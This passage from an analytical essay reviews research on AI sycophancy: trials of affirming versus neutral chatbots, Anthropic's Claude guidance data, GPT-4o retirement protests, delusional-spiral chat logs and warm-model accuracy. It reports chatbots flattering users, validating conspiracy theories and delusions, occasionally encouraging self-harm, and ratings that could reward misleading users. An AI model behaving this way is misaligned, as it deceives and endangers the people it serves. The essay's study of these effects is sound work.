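People in the affirming group still slightly preferred to get advice from friends and family, but less so than people in the neutral group. This preference was one of four main outcomes the researchers named in advance. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three, which were feeling understood by other people, humility and self-ratings. The humility result is notable because feeling understood by a partner or friend does seem to make people humbler.

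The finding on social satisfaction has had the most attention, partly because it is in the paper's title. Average satisfaction was 5.51 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the affirming group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the AIs had the same effect. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, and they measured many other secondary outcomes, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Because both groups used an AI, the difference could mean that affirmation lowered satisfaction, that neutral conversations raised it, or both.

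Ibrahim and colleagues explain it by a change in what people compare their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this change accounted statistically for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. On this explanation, Dana's sister listens as well as she ever did, but Dana now compares her with an AI that never tires of listening. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't randomise how understood people felt. Someone who had a bad week with her friends would probably report both less satisfaction and less understanding from them, whatever her AI had said.

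Familiarity may also matter, since people in the neutral group also came to feel slightly more understood by the AI. Similarly, in a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that repeated conversations had more effect than personalisation on how close participants felt to an AI.

### What the neutral comparison changes

In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people had become less satisfied because the AI turned them against their friends. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the affirming AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral AI, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

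This seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that one affirming conversation left people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. But their live experiment compared affirmation with criticism, and the criticism may have caused most of the difference. If a neutral AI leaves people's opinions unchanged, comparing it with an affirming AI measures the effect of affirmation alone. That effect may be close to zero, because people who describe a quarrel often already think they were right.

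Results from the three-week trial fit this account. People who used the affirming AI were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one.

A neutral AI may also change people's opinions, though. If people take neutral replies as implicit approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, the study could have missed a real effect of affirmation because the neutral AI had much the same effect. The two studies also measured different things. Hearing that she had done nothing wrong might not make Dana blame her sister more, but it could still lead her to decide that she needn't apologise.

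None of the AIs in these studies was assigned to judge a plan on its merits, so the trial didn't test whether people do better over several weeks with candid replies.

The researchers used a second model call to remove any leftover validating or affirming language from the neutral AI's replies. All the AIs had the same instructions on tone, but this step could easily have treated a sentence like "no wonder you are worn out" as validating. If it deleted such sentences, the neutral AI acknowledged feelings less often as well as agreeing less. Some of the benefit of feeling understood could then come from acknowledgement, which a candid assistant can also provide.

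### Which AI people choose

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming AI got 54.6% of the picks; an even split would have been a third for each AI.

People who chose the affirming AI were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often considered it the most objective. So the affirming AI's popularity isn't evidence that people mistook flattery for good advice. Many seem to have wanted company more than advice, at least for the next few minutes.

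Nearly half chose one of the other two, and a choice made after three turns may not last. One trial has tracked how people's liking for a friendly AI changes over a month.

### Friendliness that wears off

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. They adjusted the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and talked about themselves. The trial didn't vary affirmation itself, since an AI can do all of this and still disagree with its user, though a friendlier AI may also agree more.

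In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had started to like the colder versions more. The warmer versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, and this benefit faded too.

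A month of conversations with the warmer versions made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or general well-being compared with the colder versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations on a score that combined the three (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. The three-week trial of affirmation had fewer people in each group, about 340, and would probably have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

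The warmer versions left people more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, which usually go together. Across the trial, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would follow this pattern. The pattern suggests possible dependence but doesn't establish it, and most people didn't show it.

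People found a moderate level of warmth most appealing. The warmest version put them off, so a company that wanted to maximise attachment would stop well short of it. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were friendlier. The typical 2025 model was already approaching the level of warmth that had the strongest effects.

People's sense that the AI understood them declined over the month in this trial, most steeply with the warmer versions, but rose in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Perhaps the appeal of agreement fades more slowly than that of jokes and claims of feeling, but this is a guess, because the trials also used different AIs and questionnaires and took place in different countries.

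### Following an AI's advice

If affirmation makes people keener to act on an AI's advice, it matters whether they follow it and how that turns out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People reported following more than 60% of even the highest-stakes advice.

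The conversations did not improve participants' well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, there was no clear difference between the two groups (−0.02 on a combined score, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and both were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People with the energy to try something new may have been improving anyway.

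The researchers varied the AI's safety instructions, how actionable its advice was and whether it had personal information about the user. They scored the transcripts for sycophancy but did not vary affirmation. Overall sycophancy scores had no clear link with whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people who had received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice, but people who meant to follow it may have been more pleasant to talk to and so received more compliments.

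In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, the position paper that proposed letting users choose a coach, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite this trial to argue that momentary boosts may not bring lasting improvement. The trial supports this claim for a single conversation. It doesn't show that affirmation was the cause, because every group used GPT-4o with no instruction to agree or disagree. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one is better than not.

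### A supportive chatbot and a random student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to act like an ideal friend by listening, validating feelings and checking in.

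Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted the chatbot Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal, though they reported less negative feeling after chatting than the journal group did after writing. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than those of the human partners.

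Li suspects that Sam's users missed the chance to support someone in return. They showed much less empathy towards Sam than students showed towards each other, and caring for someone else may help people feel they matter. But the human partners had other advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person before texting, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the paired students exchanged contact details at the end.

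Li and colleagues varied who the students talked to but did not vary whether that partner agreed with them. Validating feelings is also closer to acknowledgement than to affirmation. The trial still bears on Dana's case because it shows that replies can comfort people every day without giving them what they lack. However, few of the students were very lonely, and the researchers caution that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

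*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial, also with students, of an app built to support well-being. The trial found improvements in positive mood, loneliness and belonging, but the last two were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 on a standardised scale. An assistant designed to make people feel better over time may therefore help slightly, but that aim is different from telling them they are right.

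### How far three weeks can take us

The only evidence on affirmation over several weeks comes from one trial. It used one underlying model, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and other models given the same instructions might affirm people more subtly or more clumsily. The participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may want different things from friends and advisers. They were also paid a median of $12 an hour, plus a bonus for finishing. Payment kept 84% of the AI users in the trial to the end, but some of them might otherwise have stopped talking to the AI. In ordinary life, people can stop using an AI if they dislike its affirmation, and may use it every night if they love it.

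Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, though the effects could be larger for some people. The researchers don't know whether the effects grow, level off or disappear after three weeks.

Longer studies are much harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, twice, about a year apart. It reports that sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. If so, a three-week trial might be too short to reveal a loss of contact that appears later. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the researchers had to correct statistically for the missing ones. Users also chose the service themselves, so some may have turned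 to it because their friendships were already fading.

### What the results mean on each theory

For a hedonist, the pleasant sessions count in favour of affirmation even though affective well-being didn't change. Suppose each session leaves Dana half a point happier on a 7-point scale for an hour. Twelve sessions give her

12 × 0.5 = 6 point-hours

of extra happiness. Spread over about 336 waking hours in three weeks, this would raise her average by less than 0.02 points, which the trial had no hope of detecting.

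Suppose she also spends three hours a day with other people, or 63 hours in all. If she enjoys that time less by only 6/63, or about 0.1 points, the loss cancels the gain. Satisfaction with social life was lower by 0.19 points. Enjoyment may not change in step with satisfaction, which is a judgement rather than a feeling, but if it fell by even half as much, the gain and loss would roughly cancel out over the three weeks. For a hedonist, whether affirmation was beneficial in this trial therefore depends on a small change in enjoyment that nobody has measured well, and on the consequences of any bad advice that people followed.

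On the simple desire theory, people who chose the affirming AI to feel understood got what they wanted. But many people also want their friends to understand them, and feeling understood by an AI doesn't fulfil that desire. If affirmation makes them expect more of their friends, it gives them new desires that their friends may not fulfil. The people in Kirk's trial who wanted the AI more while liking it less are a harder case. If the conversations no longer attracted them and they wanted more out of habit, Heathwood would say that having more did them no good.

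An informed-desire theorist would want to know whether the 54.6% would choose the same AI after learning about these results. They had tried all three AIs, so they knew what each was like to talk to for a few minutes, but not how three weeks with it might affect their view of their friends. Some would probably keep their choice, since a possible loss of 0.19 points is small compared with the benefit of comfort in a bad month.

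Sumner's theory makes satisfaction central to well-being but counts it only when it is informed. Dissatisfaction should meet the same test, so becoming less satisfied with one's social life is a direct loss only if the dissatisfaction is informed. Suppose Dana is disappointed in her sister because the AI seems to understand her better. If Dana learned that the AI agrees with everyone, she might stop comparing them, and her disappointment would have rested on a mistake.

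On value-fulfilment theory, how good the advice was for people depends on whether it suited what they cared about. The researchers analysed the replies and found that the affirming AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice. Such advice would serve Dana badly if she wants to stay close to her sister. Someone who has spent years giving in to a demanding family might need it, but an AI that affirms everyone would also have backed a decision to give in again.

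Objective-list theorists will find less evidence of harm here than they might expect. Participants spent as much time with other people as before, felt about as understood by them, and did not become less humble. Nobody tested whether participants' beliefs about their own situations became less accurate, or asked their friends whether the friendships had changed. A friend might notice that a participant calls less often about problems well before the participant does, but the trial would have recorded only the participant's answers.

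## What deployed assistants do and what their users report

Records of ordinary use show how often assistants affirm their users and what the users say about it, which a trial with paid volunteers can't show. But the records are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial, because users choose which assistant to talk to, what to discuss and when to stop.

### How often Claude is sycophantic

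Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An AI classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Three-quarters of those conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

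Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is agreeing, based only on the user's account, that their partner was "definitely gaslighting" them. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). The rate across all topics other than relationships was about 7%.

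These rates are not directly comparable with the higher rate found by Cheng and colleagues, whose study showed that models cleared half of the posters whom Reddit readers had blamed. Many of Claude's users presumably had sound plans that warranted agreement. The classifier also assessed each conversation separately, so it would probably have classified automatic agreement with a good plan as frank.

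Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of the others. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so Anthropic suspects that pushback is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. It appears to be a small part. If pushback makes sycophancy 9 points more likely, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the gap has another cause, perhaps that Claude hears only one side of each quarrel.

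Anthropic then built practice conversations about relationships based on the ways users push back, and trained newer models on them. Claude Opus 4.7, one of these models, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and did better on other topics too. This result comes from a stress test, in which the researchers had the new model continue real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, as though it had written the earlier replies itself. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much the new training contributed.

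Anthropic graded its own products, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier, and staff checked a small subset by hand. If the classifier tends to mistake gentle agreement for tact, as the models it grades may do, the 9% is too low. Anthropic says it has also begun to monitor honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

The study has no data on what people did after they got their answer. In 22% of the conversations, users mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional. Others said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional, and some of those who got a flattering answer might otherwise have had none.

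### Whether users regretted acting on what they heard

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for signs of what users did next. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and Claude again did the rating. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation rather than invented facts. In 0.048% (about one in 2,100), the user seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief.

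Most of these users showed no regret. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most said they still believed the theories. Regret came mainly from another group of about 50, who had used Claude's drafts or coaching to message romantic interests, former partners or relatives. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

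This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers relied partly on expressions of regret to identify actions that went against a user's values. Regret was therefore bound to be common in the second group. They also saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who realised months later that nobody had been following him would have little reason to reopen the old chat and say so.

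Even if regret is rare, that is weak evidence that the validation did no harm. A person who still believes the theory sees nothing to regret. Informed-desire theorists would ask how he would feel if he knew the truth, and Sumner would not count satisfaction that depends on the mistake. For a hedonist or a simple desire theorist, the lost friendships matter even if he never blames the assistant for them.

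Approval ratings have the same weakness. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated below average, but these cases were identified partly by users' regret. A company that trained its assistant only on such ratings could therefore teach it to mislead people in ways they enjoy.

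### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The best-known testimony in favour of an affirming assistant comes from users of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts the model's history. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its replies overly flattering or agreeable. On 7 August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and made GPT-5 the default, but restored the old model after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

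Many protesters described the model's removal as a loss. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "He brings me comfort and calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some users had told him they had never had anyone support them before (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*).

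We shouldn't dismiss these accounts just because the users who wrote them were upset. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new models were worse. But people who have worked with a model for a year may grieve its loss and also be right that its replacement is worse at helping them write.

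It is much harder to say how many of them valued affirmation. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sort them by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative (a post could have two reasons). No category covers being told that one is right. Some users who praised the model's empathy may have meant that it agreed with them, and others that it acknowledged their feelings.

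Some of the anger was about having no choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found that half of the posts with words like "forced" also appealed to rights, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no such language, though only 31 posts used the strongest terms. Users also mourn other models. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set a retirement date for the model in November 2026, fans objected and called its replacement inferior. People can miss an assistant because they are used to it, whether or not it flattered them.

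The protesters also don't represent users in general. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270, with an average of about ten posts each. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or who felt that GPT-4o had talked her into a bad decision, had no reason to post under #keep4o. OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, but that figure understates the model's appeal. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most of the users it counted couldn't have chosen it.

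### What their testimony shows on each theory

For a hedonist, people are good judges of their own comfort, and someone who says the model calmed her on bad nights is probably right. She is less able to judge whether another assistant, or a friend, would have helped her more. A hedonist would also count the grief users felt when GPT-4o was removed. Parfit's addict was guaranteed a lifetime's supply of injections, but GPT-4o's users depended on a company that could withdraw the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes some campaigners' attempt to solve this problem by proposing that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could run it.

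The protesters' case is strongest under the simple desire theory. They wanted this particular model, many of them intensely and for months, and its retirement frustrated that desire. But that doesn't mean each affirming reply was good for them. A user might have wanted both to keep GPT-4o and to write a good novel. Keeping the model could have satisfied the first desire while its praise made the second less likely to be fulfilled.

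OpenAI had publicly admitted the flattery in the April update before most of the protests began, so many campaigners must have known of the model's reputation and wanted it anyway. This matters on an informed-desire theory, because they still wanted the model despite knowing at least some of the relevant information. But a user can know that a model tends to flatter people without knowing the fact that would bear on her decisions, which is that it would have praised her business plan whatever the figures were. The campaigners also weren't asking for the withdrawn update, so their loyalty to GPT-4o doesn't show that they wanted its most flattering version.

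Sumner would give considerable weight to the judgment of a user who knows how the model works and still counts her time with it among the better parts of her life. Anyone who tells her she is wrong risks being called paternalistic. On value-fulfilment theory, an assistant that helped a user finish creative projects has a better claim to have benefited her than one that only praised her. An objective-list theorist can agree that finishing the projects was good for her and still doubt that the companionship was friendship, even if it felt like friendship.

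### Chat logs from delusional spirals

The most serious reports concern users who became deluded during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them found through a support group. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and all of them treated the chatbot as sentient. Most of the conversations that the researchers could attribute to a model were with GPT-4o.

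An AI model labelled each message using 28 codes, which the researchers had developed by reading the logs, and it agreed moderately well with human raters. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures overstate how often the chatbots affirmed users, because the sycophancy category includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener does. That code applied to 36% of chatbot messages. In 37.5% of messages, however, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, which is clearly affirmation.

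Even a rate of 80% wouldn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers selected people who had been harmed and had no logs from contented heavy users for comparison. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone couldn't explain why these 19 became deluded. The delusions could also have increased the sycophancy, since a user who keeps announcing great discoveries gives a chatbot more grandiose claims to agree with. Still, the logs show that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a delusion, when a friend would probably have raised doubts.

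Chatbots can comfort users in crisis without approving of suicide or self-harm. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. In about 10% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm, and these were the dangerous replies. Therapists try to acknowledge a person's despair while also protecting them.

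Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Characterizing the spiral*, a research review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, but many of them may have been ill already, and the estimate doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on them. The review proposes that sycophancy strengthens delusions in combination with two other chatbot features, mirroring a user's language and personalising content, but this hypothesis still needs testing. Testing it is difficult because other causes can be involved. In one published case, a patient relapsed after returning to a chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

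Theories of well-being almost all agree that these cases are bad for users. Fear, broken relationships and false beliefs about one's own life are bad on almost any view, and users who were convinced of something untrue would rarely have wanted to believe it if they had known it was false. A hedonist would still count the few weeks of excitement that a supposed grand discovery can bring as a benefit.

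### A year with an AI companion

Following the same people over time should help to show whether chatbot use comes before or after changes in well-being. *Living with AI Companions*, the two-wave survey of Character.AI users, measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of these is a measure of affirmation, though companion chatbots often provide it.

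People who used the chatbots heavily in the first survey tended to remain heavy users in the second, and heavy users in the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. After the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use, heavier use in the first survey was not directly linked to lower well-being in the second.

Because the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, it can't show which changed first. Suppose someone lost her job in the spring, became unhappy, stopped going out and began talking to a chatbot every evening. Her unhappiness would have led to the chatbot use (reverse causation), but her answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot had kept her at home. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier doesn't help, because she was fine then. A third survey, between the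 other two, would make it easier to see whether heavy use came before the decline.

Selection is a further problem, because the people who kept using Character.AI may differ from those who stopped in ways that affect the result. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants still in the study had stopped using it. If some of them stopped because they had made new friends, the people still using it would look worse off even if it had done them no harm.

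The links were also small. Using the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of less than 0.03 standard deviations. A few people could have withdrawn almost completely without changing the average much, but an average this small gives little support to the idea that AI companionship makes most users miserable.

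### Warmer models make more mistakes

If comfort is often good for people and unearned approval often isn't, developers would do best to provide comfort without unearned approval. A study in Nature, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggests that this takes deliberate effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer without changing the content. They then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions with known answers.

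The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when users sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself doesn't explain the errors. The warm models performed almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

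The questions had factual answers, unlike a request for advice about a café. But Dana's message could easily contain the worst combination for a warm model, an emotion to soothe and a false belief to correct. She might write that she is exhausted and miserable in her job, and that the café has an 80% chance of success. Users in this position are probably the ones who most want comfort, and they may also have the most to lose from a wrong answer.

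The experiment doesn't show that comfort and approval are inseparable. The researchers used validating language, along with empathy and informal wording, to make replies warmer, so the models may have learned approval as part of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them to be. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone didn't noticeably weaken a critical verdict.

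A developer could try training a model on replies that both acknowledge the user's sadness and correct the false belief. It would then have to test the model on messages like Dana's and score comfort and accuracy separately, because a single rating of how supportive a reply feels could reward the model for agreeing with the false belief.
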